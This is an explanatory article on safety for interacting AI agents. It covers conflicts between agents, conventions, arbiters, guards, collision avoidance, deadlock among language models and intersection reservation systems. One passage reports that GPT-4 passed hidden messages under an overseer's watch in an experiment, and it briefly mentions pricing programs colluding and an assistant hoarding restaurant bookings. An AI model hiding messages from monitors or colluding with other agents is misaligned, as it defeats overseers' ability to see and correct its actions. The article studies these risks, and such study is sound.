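# Safety for many interacting AI agents: inside each agent or in shared coordination layers

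## What a conflict between agents is, and where safety can sit

An AI agent is a system, usually software built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions. One agent might book a traveller's flights while another runs part of a data center. Agents often share an environment, such as a calendar, a codebase or a market, where together they can cause harm that none would cause alone. Multi-agent safety is the part of AI safety that deals with such harm.

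Much of the risk from interacting agents comes from conflict. Two or more agents are in conflict when their actions or plans cannot all succeed, or when their actions together cause harm. This can happen even if no agent is hostile or badly made, and even if the agents know nothing about each other.

Designers can address conflicts between agents inside each agent or in a coordination layer that the agents share. In-agent safety depends on what each agent senses, decides and is disposed to do, so the designer works on the agent's own rules, training or values. A coordination layer is anything shared and external to the agents that informs, constrains or decides their actions. In road traffic, a driver's habit of keeping a safe distance is in-agent safety, and a traffic light is a coordination layer.

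### Safe alone, unsafe together

Suppose a company runs its website on rented servers and has two agents, each with a reasonable target, control how many it rents. The cost agent removes servers to keep average use above 60%, because idle servers waste money. The reliability agent adds servers to keep average use below 50%, so that the site has spare capacity for a sudden rush of visitors.

Suppose the current traffic would keep exactly six servers fully busy, so average use with n servers is 6/n. The cost agent needs nine servers or fewer to keep average use above 60%, and the reliability agent needs thirteen or more to keep it below 50%, so no number of servers satisfies both. At nine servers the reliability agent starts adding servers, at thirteen the cost agent starts removing them, and at ten, eleven or twelve both act at once. A change in traffic would shift these numbers, but average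 use can never be both above 60% and below 50%, so the agents undo each other's work for as long as they run.

Each agent passes when tested alone. The cost agent trims the group to nine servers and stops, and the reliability agent builds it up to thirteen and stops. The fault lies in the combination of the two. Swapping their thresholds removes the conflict, because the cost agent then acts only below 50% and the reliability agent only above 60%, so neither acts at ten, eleven or twelve servers.

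Cloud customers run into versions of this loop. A reply in *EC2 auto scaling*, a thread on Amazon's support forum, describes a group of servers that adds one when use is above 50% and removes one when use is below 50%. Three servers at 60% become four at about 45%, which triggers a removal, and the cycle repeats. The reply recommends leaving a gap between the thresholds. In another thread, *ECS Service auto scaling policy conflict the one to other policy*, a customer complains that a rule based on processor use adds capacity and a rule based on memory use promptly removes it.

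A better test of each agent could catch the problem only by also rejecting agents that are safe in other pairings. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a short proof of this, which the servers can illustrate. Suppose we add two lenient agents: a cost agent that keeps use above 40% and a reliability agent that keeps it below 80%. The strict cost agent works well with the lenient reliability agent, with use settling between 60% and 80%. The lenient cost agent works well with the strict reliability agent, with use settling between 40% and 50%. A test that judges agents one at a time, and passes every agent that belongs to a safe pair, therefore has to pass all four, including the two strict agents, which are unsafe together. A harsher test could fail one of the strict agents, but it would then ban an agent that does no harm when paired with a lenient one.

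Agents can also be dangerous together without conflicting with each other. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability, can reach it jointly. The smallest case needs three capabilities, where the third requires both of the others. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can post to the public web, neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs cannot represent this, because the danger depends on having both capabilities at once.

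None of this is peculiar to AI. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces it to older software research on "feature interaction", where components that are valid on their own misbehave when engineers combine them. Mobile networks have a useful classification of such clashes. In the Open RAN design, separate control programs known as xApps adjust the same radio network, and *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) sets out three types of conflict between them:

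- In a direct conflict, two programs control the same setting.
- In an indirect conflict, they control different settings that affect the same measure of performance.
- In an implicit conflict, they pursue different measures through different settings, but one setting quietly influences the other.

The server example is a direct conflict. So is the case in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), where a coverage program and an energy-saving program both request changes to transmit power. Listing which agent controls which setting is enough to find direct conflicts, but it can miss the other two types.

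They can also make a system steadily worse. *Introduction to Control Theory* (Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues, 2008) describes a web server with two automatic policies. One slows the processor when the server has little work, which delays responses. The other reacts to slow responses by admitting fewer requests, which leaves the server with even less work, so throughput falls with each cycle.

### A convention, a registry and an arbiter

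A *convention* is a rule that every agent adopts in advance and follows without any component enforcing it at run time. In the server example, both agents could adopt the rule that reliability comes first whenever the two targets conflict. The group then settles at thirteen servers, provided both agents have adopted the same rule and follow it.

A *registry* is a shared record of which agents exist, what they can do or what they intend, but it has no power to decide between them. Each agent would enter its target and next planned change before acting, so the cost agent could find out that the reliability agent will replace any server it removes. The loop stops only if one agent then gives way, and the registry doesn't determine which.

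An *arbiter* is a component with authority to decide which of several conflicting actions goes ahead. Both agents would send it their proposed number of servers, and it would pick one. If it always picked the larger, the group would settle at thirteen, whatever the cost agent kept proposing.

Agents that exchange messages also need a *protocol*, a set of agreed rules for the messages and their order. A protocol might require each agent to announce a change and wait ten seconds for objections, without specifying what happens if another agent objects. Registries and arbiters both need protocols, but two agents can also use one without an intermediary.

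The cost agent misses its target under both the convention and the arbiter. No number of servers meets both agents' targets, so coordination can end the loop, but someone still has to choose which agent misses its target.

Commercial cloud software makes that choice with a fixed rule. According to AWS's *Dynamic scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, when two scaling policies are triggered at the same time, the service follows the one that leaves more servers running. If a group has eight servers, and one policy would remove three while another would remove a quarter of them, the service removes two. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the manual for a widely used system that runs software across many machines, describes a similar rule in which the autoscaler calculates a desired size from each measurement and uses the largest. The autoscaler also dampens rapid swings, which the manual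 calls thrashing. By default, it ignores deviations of up to 10%, and before shrinking a group it uses the highest size recommended in the past five minutes. Damping alone would do little for two separate agents with incompatible targets, because they would still undo each other's work, only more slowly.

An arbiter can only settle a conflict that reaches it, so the rule for simultaneous proposals doesn't help when proposals come one after the other. AWS warns that one type of policy can remove servers before another type is ready to do so. Nothing blocks the removal, and the slower policy may then order the servers back.

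### What better information can cure

Whether sharing more information resolves a conflict between agents depends on why they clash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents have the same objective and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. *Conflict*, in their usage, arises between agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap. It covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high at customers' expense.

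Their definition of "conflict" is narrower than the one we use here, which covers any incompatible or jointly harmful actions, whatever the agents' objectives. We call the narrower sense "mixed-motive conflict".

Information helps most with miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, on American driving rules, where cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, where cars pull left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. This was a small test of old models, but the mechanism does not depend on the model. Both drivers had the same aim, but they followed different conventions, each good on its own. If they had been able to talk, one could have announced a side and the other could have followed, and neither would have had a reason to lie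 or deviate.

In an IBM experiment, sharing one measurement was enough to end a conflict between two control programs. Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, ran two existing products on one server with a steady load. A power manager slowed the processor to stay under a limit of 100 watts. A performance manager had no reading of the processor's speed and calculated as if the processor always ran at its full 3,000 MHz. When the processor slowed, the performance manager therefore overestimated the computing that each request needed and let fewer requests through. With less to do, the processor drew less power, so the power manager sped it up again. The estimates fell, the requests returned, and the cycle repeated. The researchers had expected a steady state but got large, persistent swings. When they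 gave the performance manager the true processor speed, the swings stopped without a central controller.

Wikipedia offers a larger but disputed case. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted how often the encyclopedia's editing bots undid each other's changes between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, a bot reversed other bots' edits 105 times on average over the decade, compared with 3 times for a human reversing other humans, though bots also edit far more. Most of the clashes involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. Coauthor Taha Yasseri stressed in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots were not competing and all served the same goal. The clashes were therefore a case of miscoordination. Tsvetkova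 and colleagues believe they ended after 2013, when many editions began to draw the language links from Wikidata, a shared database.

Whether those events were fights at all is disputed. In *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) classified the same kind of events by their edit summaries, and they present their results as a refutation of the earlier conclusions. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* explains that bots often reverse each other during routine work. For example, if a bot adds a date to a "citation needed" tag and a later edit deletes the whole paragraph, the count of reversals goes up by one. The objection seems right about the counting. Undone work is evidence of conflict only if the two plans were incompatible or the undoing did harm. The server agents meet the first condition, because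 each can reach its target only if the other misses.

Sharing more information also would not resolve their conflict. Neither agent was mistaken about anything, and even if both knew every reading, threshold and planned change, no number of servers would meet both targets. The loop is still off the Pareto frontier, because holding the group at eleven servers would leave both agents about as close to their targets without the constant starting and stopping. But neither agent has a reason to settle for that outcome.

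In other mixed-motive conflicts, information helps up to a point. Agents that are unsure what the other side will accept may make incompatible demands and miss a deal both would have preferred. Sharing this information honestly would fix the problem, but private information is a bargaining advantage, so each side has a motive to withhold it. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, but warn that mixed-motive conflict and collusion may get worse. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which better information about the other diners would not prevent.

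More communication between agents can help them collude, so the information that helps prevent collusion is what reaches their overseer. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages under an overseer's watch 26% of the time, and the models did considerably better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

Who owns the agents also matters. A company that runs both server agents can rewrite their targets. The IBM researchers did something similar in advance by having an administrator set a single formula that scored performance and subtracted a penalty for power use, so a person chose the balance between the two. If two companies each own one of the agents, nobody can set that formula for both unless the companies agree on someone to do it.

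### Three questions about placement

A designer deciding whether safety should sit inside or outside the agents has three separate questions to answer: who holds the information about what the agents are doing, who decides what to do when their actions clash, and who can stop an action. A single design can place some of these roles inside the agents and others outside.

| Design | Who holds the information | Who makes the decision | Who can stop an action |
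|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Each agent | Each agent, by the common rule | Nobody |
| The two managers of Kephart and colleagues | Each manager, plus readings they pass to each other | Each manager | Neither can stop the other |
| Registry | The shared record | Each agent | Nobody |
| Arbiter that only issues instructions | The arbiter | The arbiter | Nobody |
| Guard | The guard | Each agent, among the actions still open to it | The guard |
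| The scaling service of AWS | The service | The service, among the policies' proposals | The service |

A *guard*, in the fifth row, is an outside component that checks each proposed action and blocks any that a rule forbids. Unlike an arbiter, it does not choose between agents, and it can work with only one agent present.

The convention sits near one end of this range and the scaling service near the other, but neither is a pure case. The convention works only because the designers agreed on it beforehand, which is a kind of coordination, and the scaling service can choose only among the proposals that its policies make. In the mixed rows, an arbiter without the power to stop anything depends on obedience, as an air traffic controller depends on the pilot who flies the plane. A guard does not depend on obedience as long as every action passes through it, but it can block only the actions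 it can identify as harmful from its rules and data.

Sometimes designers cannot choose how much a coordination layer knows about each agent. Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance*, point out that engineers often cannot design power controls and applications jointly, because nobody can see into all the modules. An application hosted in the cloud, for example, runs on someone else's machines. AI agents from rival companies are likely to be in the same position, so a layer that needs to read every agent's plans will not suit them.

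### Stated rules and enforced rules

The power to stop an action also separates stated rules from enforced rules, even when their wording is identical. For example, "never run fewer than ten servers" is a *stated rule* if it is only a line in the cost agent's instructions. Such a rule comes from outside the agent but works only if the agent follows it, and how reliably AI agents do so is an empirical question. The same rule is an *enforced rule* if a component outside the agent upholds it by blocking an action or attaching a consequence to it.

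*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, distinguishes "regimentation", which makes a violation impossible, from "enforcement", which responds to a violation, for example with a sanction. The term "enforced rule", as defined above, covers both. The AWS scaling service regiments the size of a group. If the maximum is three servers, two are running, and a policy orders three more, the service adds only one. Enforcement in the paper's sense could mean adding all three and charging the policy's owner a penalty.

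Grossi and colleagues note that people usually regard regimentation as more predictable and less flexible. A hard minimum of ten servers is predictable, but it also applies at night, when three would do. A charge for going below ten would let the cost agent shrink the group whenever the savings exceed the charge, which is sensible at night but could be disastrous an hour before a sale. A charge also has no effect on an agent that ignores it when making decisions. Very heavy penalties can backfire, because an agent that has already incurred the worst one has no further reason to comply.

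Some rules cannot be regimented, meaning that no mechanism can make violations impossible. A library can fine a reader who keeps a book too long, but it cannot make lateness impossible. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) models a guard as a function that takes the history of a system so far and returns the set of next states it allows. An ideal guard prevents every violation, forbids nothing that the norm permits, and always leaves at least one move open. No guard can do all three for an obligation without a deadline, such as "release idle servers eventually". An agent that has not yet released the servers has not yet broken the rule, so the guard never has grounds to step in. If the guard required immediate release, it would forbid delays that the rule allows. Even where a guard can succeed, it may have to look many steps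 ahead, because a harmless-looking move can lead to a state from which every path ends in a violation.

A guard may also reduce the cost of a conflict without resolving it. If the server group has a hard minimum of ten machines and a hard maximum of twelve, the two agents will keep adding and removing machines within that range forever.

Grossi and colleagues describe an option between prevention and punishment, which is to let the action happen, check the result, and undo the action if the result breaks the rule. Their example is a ban on throwing a six. Preventing sixes in advance requires banning the dice, whereas a rollback lets the player throw and cancels only the sixes. Databases work this way when two updates conflict. Rollback would also suit the servers, since the company can rent back tomorrow what it gave up today. It would not suit an agent that sends emails or transfers money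 to strangers, because those actions may be impossible to undo by the time anyone checks the result.

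## Conflict avoidance built into each agent

A designer can give each agent a rule for avoiding conflicts with the others. Unlike guards and rollbacks, this needs nothing outside the agents. Roboticists have developed this idea most precisely, because conflicts between moving robots are collisions, which they can predict with geometry.

### Half a swerve each

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a widely used method by Jur van den Berg and colleagues, lets robots avoid each other without exchanging messages. Each robot observes the position, size and velocity of its neighbours and repeats these steps many times a second:

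1. It subtracts a neighbour's velocity from its own. The result, the relative velocity, describes how the robot would move if the neighbour stood still.
2. It finds every relative velocity that would lead to a collision within a set time, called the horizon. For two discs with centres at p_A and p_B and radii r_A and r_B, a relative velocity v belongs to this set if |p_B − p_A − tv| < r_A + r_B at some time t before the horizon. Drawn on paper, the set is a cone that opens towards the neighbour. Its tip is rounded off, because a very slow approach takes longer than the horizon.
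3. If the current relative velocity lies inside the cone, the robot finds the smallest change, u, that would bring it to the edge.
4. It takes on half of that change. It must shift its own velocity by at least u/2 in the direction of u, and it counts on the neighbour to shift by at least u/2 the opposite way.
5. With several neighbours, the robot has one such limit for each. Among the velocities that satisfy all the limits, it picks the one closest to its preferred velocity.

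If both robots keep to their limits, the two halves add up to at least u. The relative velocity then leaves the cone, and the robots cannot collide within the time horizon.

This guarantee holds only if every robot follows the same procedure and measures the others correctly. It also assumes that robots can change velocity instantly, which cars and aircraft cannot do. At least one velocity must also satisfy all the limits at once. In a dense crowd there may be none, and ORCA then uses the velocity that breaks the limits least, but the guarantee no longer applies.

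Suppose two discs, each with a radius of 0.5 m, approach head-on at 1 m/s each. Their centres are 4 m apart and the horizon is 3 seconds. The relative velocity is 2 m/s and the discs touch when their centres are 1 m apart, so they will collide after 1.5 seconds unless they change velocity. Swerving takes a smaller change than braking, which would have to cut the closing speed to 1 m/s to delay the collision to the horizon. The sides of the cone leave the line between the centres at an angle whose sine is 1/4, the combined radius divided by the distance. The nearest side is therefore 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 m/s from the current relative velocity. Each disc makes half of that change, 0.25 m/s, and they just graze past each other.

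But the cone has two sides, and in a head-on approach they are equally near. If each disc swerves to its own right, they pass. If one swerves to its right and the other to its left, they drift towards the same wall, still facing each other. Their sideways movements cancel out, so swerving only reduces their closing speed from 2 to 1.875 m/s, and they collide after 1.6 seconds instead of 1.5.

The discs can recalculate before then, but the same tie recurs with less room to resolve it. By the time the centres are 2 m apart, each disc's share has grown from 0.25 to about 0.47 m/s. Pedestrians have the same problem when they keep stepping aside in the same direction.

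Local avoidance still needs a shared convention about which side to pass on. Two copies of the same program may have one by accident, because they break ties the same way. Two manufacturers would have to agree on a side in advance, or have their robots exchange a message to choose one, as the collision-avoidance units on airliners do.

### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposed designing such conventions deliberately. One of its examples was a plan at Stanford to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. If the robots settled every encounter as it arose, they would negotiate at every step or flood a central controller with requests. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of its path prevents head-on encounters.

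In their model, a social law is a list of prohibitions, each of which bans an action in certain states. The designer chooses "focal states" that agents may need to travel between, such as the loading points in a warehouse. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, as long as the other agents also obey the law. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would not be useful. Each added prohibition makes the other agents more predictable but leaves an agent fewer actions to plan with.

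Two of their traffic laws, both for robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns, show how much the choice of law matters. Under the first law, every robot keeps moving along one fixed loop that passes through every cell. The robots need no sensors, never collide and always reach their destinations. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, however, a robot may need almost a million steps to reach the cell just behind it.

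The second law lays a network of one-way main roads over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and sets rules for moving within the blocks between the roads. Robots must be able to sense others one cell away, and must be few relative to the size of the grid. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes roughly t + 2n, so when n is 1,000, a 1,000-step trip takes around 3,000 steps.

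Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. Checking a proposed law is quick, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into the problem of finding a law. An agent can pass each stage of its route only if the law bans certain other actions. A ban that opens one stage can close another, so the designer needs a combination of bans that leaves every stage passable.

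This result is less of an obstacle in practice because designers need to find a law only once, before the agents start. The problem also becomes tractable for agents whose state splits into a few separate parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, as long as only a few laws affect each part. People can often write a good law without search, as they did with the rule of keeping right.

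If several laws are useful, designers have to choose one. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, suggest the law that constrains agents least, because it leaves them the most freedom to adapt when their goals or abilities change.

### Whether a convention is inside or outside

A convention that everyone has agreed to but nobody enforces is hard to classify as either part of each agent or a coordination layer. A robot has no basis for choosing right over left on its own, because both are equally good. The choice has to come from something the agents share, such as a highway code, which is a reason to count the convention as a coordination layer.

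But once the agents are running, a convention operates entirely inside them. Drivers would keep to the right even if the office that wrote the highway code closed, whereas a junction loses its coordination when its traffic lights fail. For safety, this seems more important than where the convention came from, because the things that can go wrong on the road, a driver's perception and willingness to comply, are both inside the agent. A convention is therefore best treated as in-agent safety with a shared origin.

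So it matters whether the agents have a reason to comply. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) studies agents that judge each action by its worst possible outcome. Roughly, a law is *stable* if no agent can guarantee itself a better result by breaking it while the others obey. Keeping right is stable because a driver who moves to the left meets oncoming traffic. The rule that reliability comes first would end the loop between the two server agents, but it gives the cost agent no such reason to comply. The cost agent can still get closer to its target by removing servers, at least until the reliability agent replaces them.

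A law that permits several actions can be stable in situations where a law that prescribes only one is not. Suppose two delivery robots use two parking bays, and one wants to share a bay while the other wants to be alone. Any fixed assignment of bays gives one of them a reason to move. A law that lets both use either bay and forbids only blocking the road gives neither a reason to break it, provided blocking the road would not guarantee either robot a better outcome. Tennenholtz proves that stable laws permitting several actions exist in more situations than stable fixed assignments do, but that some conflicts have no stable law. In those cases a designer needs enforcement, or prosocial agents, which give weight to others' welfare as well as their own goals.

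### Learned separation in air corridors

Agents can also learn to keep apart without a handwritten rule. Much of the recent work concerns "advanced air mobility", which covers air taxis, delivery drones and similar aircraft. Aviation planners have proposed giving this traffic its own corridors, and in the long-term US vision, air traffic controllers will not manage the aircraft inside them.

In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) trained simulated aircraft with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The aircraft earned rewards for entering a corridor, leaving it and reaching a goal, and received penalties for coming within 300 m of each other. Training was centralized and used three aircraft at a time. In the tests, each aircraft chose its own turns and speed from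 local observations, with no controller directing traffic.

The aircraft stayed inside the corridor boundaries at least 94% of the time, but they kept their distance from each other much less reliably as traffic grew. The table shows the share of time in corridors that aircraft spent too close to another aircraft.

| Aircraft | One corridor | Two corridors in a row | Corridor that splits in two |
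|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| 10 | 14% | 17% | 12% |

With ten aircraft, 83% to 92% reached their goal within the 150 seconds allowed. Aloor and Balakrishnan report no collisions, but they count a collision only when the distance between two aircraft falls to zero, which is a lenient standard. In practice, another safety system would have to step in whenever two aircraft came too close.

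A follow-up, *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan, 2026), trained a policy with five aircraft in a single corridor, then ran it without retraining on larger networks, with up to 18 corridors and 40 aircraft. The aircraft did not exchange plans, and each learned where its next corridor was only when it left the previous one. In the largest network, 97% of the 40 aircraft finished their routes, and they spent 3.3% of their time too close to another aircraft. In the hardest layout, which had two merges in succession, only 88% of 40 aircraft finished, and they spent 5.78% of their time too close to another. When some aircraft were slower than others, the faster ones learned to wait for the gaps between corridors before overtaking.

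These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones, although they look much better. The second study halved the minimum separation to 150 m and enlarged the airspace as it added corridors and aircraft. Forty aircraft spread over 18 corridors may be less crowded than ten in one. The results are therefore good evidence that the policy works in larger networks, but weaker evidence that it works in denser traffic.

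How much of this safety comes from within each aircraft is also debatable. In the second study, every aircraft flies with a copy of one policy, so its neighbours react much as they did in training. In effect, the aircraft share an unwritten convention. The tests included both fast and slow aircraft, but none that had learned separately, as aircraft from rival manufacturers might have. The aircraft also relied on fixed corridors, assigned routes and metered entry, all imposed from outside.

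Penalties during training discourage close approaches but cannot rule them out. Aloor and colleagues therefore expect their policy to work alongside a separate system that prevents imminent collisions. Their simulations left out wind, lost communications and aircraft failures.

### Deadlock

Agents deadlock when each waits for another and none can move. Symmetry is a common cause. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses robots that avoid collisions without central control, and finds that symmetrical starting points and goals necessarily lead to deadlock. Giving the robots different controller settings is not enough to prevent it. The paper also demonstrates that groups of two and three robots can get out of a deadlock without a central controller.

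It is better to break the symmetry before the robots get stuck. In *LIVEPOINT*, Chen and Chandra (2025) simulated two small drones meeting at a crossing and at a doorway that only one can fit through at a time. An adapted version of ORCA ended in a collision in all 50 runs of each scenario. Another method, which enforces fixed safety limits, collided in every doorway run and deadlocked in every crossing run. Their own method detects the symmetry early and slows one drone down without changing its path. It had no collisions or deadlocks in either scenario. The comparison may be unfair to ORCA, since they ran its avoidance strategy inside their own control system.

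The first drone has to reach the doorway and clear it by its own length by the time the second arrives. From four lengths away, it must fly 1.25 times as fast as the second, and from one length away, twice as fast. Chen and Chandra require a factor of at least two. Even this method needs some initial difference between the drones. The proof that it always has a unique solution assumes that their velocities differ, and the simulation updates the drones in a fixed order.

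Language models can also deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested them on the dining philosophers, a classic computing puzzle. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. In each run, five copies of the same model played the philosophers, acting simultaneously and without talking. Across five models from 2025, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including runs that timed out before everyone had eaten enough. Philosophers that moved at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs.

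One extra paragraph of instructions prevented deadlock in all 20 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer, though with so few runs the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%. The paragraph told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. This works because the group can get stuck only if everyone holds the fork on the same side. Telling philosophers to wait a turn or two at random also prevented deadlock, but the group then ate less than half as many meals.

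Letting agents exchange messages before each move helped only when they had enough rounds to do so. With one round, 87% of runs still deadlocked, while none of the 20 runs with three rounds did. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that the agents need several rounds to settle on different roles, because in a single round each agent announces its plan before seeing any other agent's.

An ordering rule therefore looks like the best way to handle deadlock, because it adds almost no overhead and the agents don't have to exchange messages while they run. But it works only if the agents differ in some way they all recognise, such as the numbers assigned to the philosophers.

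### Oscillation

Agents oscillate when they keep overcorrecting for each other. Suppose each of the two discs assumes the other will hold its course, and so makes the full change of 0.5 m/s instead of half. They now have more room than they need. At the next calculation, each disc finds that it could return to its straight course and still clear the other if the other keeps swerving, so both return and are heading straight at each other again.

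ORCA prevents this by having each disc make half of the change needed to avoid a collision, so a disc that returned to its old course alone would put the pair back on a collision course. The equal split is a convention, and any other split that added up to the whole change would work too, as long as both discs used it.

For agents that adjust plans instead of velocities, the best protection is to design the problem so that their adjustments must eventually stop. *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* (Im, 2026) studies neighbouring airspace sectors that each shift departure times to reduce their own overload. Under mild conditions, any change that helps the sector making it also lowers a score shared by all the sectors. Because the number of possible schedules is finite, the score cannot fall forever, and the sectors eventually stop changing their plans. The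 two server agents keep returning to the same numbers of servers, which shows that they have no such score.

The sectors may still settle on a bad schedule. In simulations with a day of European flight data, Im found that overload fell substantially when each sector gave even a little weight to the others' overload.

### Mixed conventions and non-participants

A convention can also fail because agents have learned different ones. This happened in an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, where the American-trained and Indian-trained driving models blocked an ambulance. The models worked only from text descriptions of each road scene, written by GPT-4 Vision, which can interpret images. Each model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. The researchers note that the experiment was simple and left out complex sensors and continuous steering.

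Talking would have solved their problem, but agents do not always have time to talk. When they don't, something in the environment can indicate which convention applies, as a sign at a border shows drivers which side of the road to use. Designers could also train agents with partners that follow various conventions, so that the agents learn to adapt. But two adaptable drivers might each switch to the other's side at the same moment and have the same problem as the two discs.

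Non-participants are harder to deal with because they may follow no convention. If one of the two discs ignores ORCA and flies straight on, the other disc's half of the course change is not enough. Their centres would pass within about 0.5 m when they need 1 m, so the discs would collide after about 1.6 seconds. Recalculating helps because the participating disc can make half of the remaining change each time, but it is no longer guaranteed to avoid a collision.

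Social laws have the same weakness. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe robots that follow a fixed loop without sensors, so if one stopped, the next would hit it. They left open how vulnerable a society of agents would be to rogue members.

The usual solution is for an agent to treat a non-participant as a moving obstacle and make the whole change itself. The first disc would then swerve by 0.5 m/s and get past. This works in open space, but not always in tight spaces. Chen and Chandra also tested a drone that had to avoid a second one flying a preset path, and it collided in all 50 runs at the doorway and all 50 at the crossing.

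The reply also requires an agent to know which of its neighbours participate. If two participants treat each other as obstacles, both make the full change and the oscillation returns. If an agent mistakes a non-participant for a participant, it makes too small a change. Agents that cannot identify participants by observation need an outside source, such as a registry.

### Hidden intentions

ORCA works without knowledge of a robot's destination, because the robot's current velocity is a good enough guide to where it will be in the next few seconds. Software agents rarely give such a warning. When one is about to delete a file or buy the last ticket, the first sign may be the completed action. In-agent avoidance is therefore likely to transfer poorly from robots to software unless the agents announce what they intend to do.

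Some agents have reasons to keep information private. Im considers airlines that compete for runway slots and do not want to reveal what a delay would cost them. One proposed remedy is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a coordinator draws a joint plan at random from a set of possible plans and tells each airline only its own part. The coordinator sets the odds of each plan so that no airline can expect to gain by ignoring its instructions while the others follow theirs, so nobody has to enforce the plan.

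The coordinator still has to estimate the airlines' costs, and if its estimates are wrong, an airline may do better by deviating from the plan. Im therefore describes a more cautious version, which keeps the probability of this below a chosen level but leaves fewer plans to choose from. In a second remedy, airlines trade credits until they agree on an order of arrival, without disclosing how much each position is worth to them. Both remedies leave the final decision with each airline, but the first needs a coordinator and the second needs a shared trading system, so neither can be achieved by designing a single agent.

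## Arbiters and shared decision procedures

In Im's runway example, a coordinator suggests a plan and each airline decides whether to follow it. An arbiter makes the decision itself. It needs enough information about the proposed actions to tell which ones clash, and a rule for choosing between them. Its decisions must also take effect, either because the agents obey it or because it can block the actions it has refused. A drone registry supplies only the information.

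A traffic light on a fixed timer is an arbiter with almost no information. It doesn't detect waiting cars, so a driver can sit at a red light at night with no other car in sight. An arbiter that received each car's plans in advance could do much better.

### Reserving a place in an intersection

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, replaced the traffic light with a program called an intersection manager. Each self-driving car has its own program, a driver agent, which books a passage through the intersection much as a guest books a hotel room:

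1. **Request.** As the car approaches, the driver agent sends its expected arrival time and speed, the direction it wants to take, the car's size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. **Simulation.** The manager divides the intersection into a grid of n × n tiles. It simulates the car's path and notes which tiles the car would occupy at each moment, with a margin for small errors. It first tries a crossing in which the car accelerates to top speed, and if that clashes with another booking, it tries one at a steady speed.
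3. **Grant or refusal.** If both versions need a tile that another car has reserved for the same moment, the manager refuses. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that fixes the car's time, lane and acceleration.
4. **Crossing.** A car with a grant must cross exactly as the confirmation prescribes, and cancels if it cannot arrive on time. A car without a grant must not enter. It slows down, stops at the line if necessary, and asks again.

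Many cars can cross the intersection in different directions at once, as long as no two need the same tile at the same moment. When two requests conflict, the system grants the earlier one. This first-come, first-served rule is crude, but according to *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), it requires only the minimum information a reservation system needs to run.

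A lost message delays a car slightly but cannot cause a collision, because each side makes the safer assumption. A driver agent assumes it has no reservation until it receives a confirmation. The manager assumes that every confirmation it sent has arrived, and keeps the reserved tiles free.

Dresner and Stone first simulated an intersection with one lane in each direction and a speed limit of 25 m/s (90 km/h). At about one car per second, traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds were all over capacity, and queues grew without limit. A manager with only four tiles handled the same traffic and added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. In a larger test, with three lanes in each direction and some cars turning, the manager's average delay peaked at about 0.35 seconds, close to the delay for imaginary cars that could drive through each other. A computerized stop sign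 added about three seconds even in light traffic.

These results come from one simulated intersection without pedestrians. The lights ran on fixed cycles, and lights that respond to waiting cars might have narrowed the gap. But the gap is large, because a light stops whole lanes whether or not there is cross traffic, while the manager keeps apart only the cars whose paths would meet.

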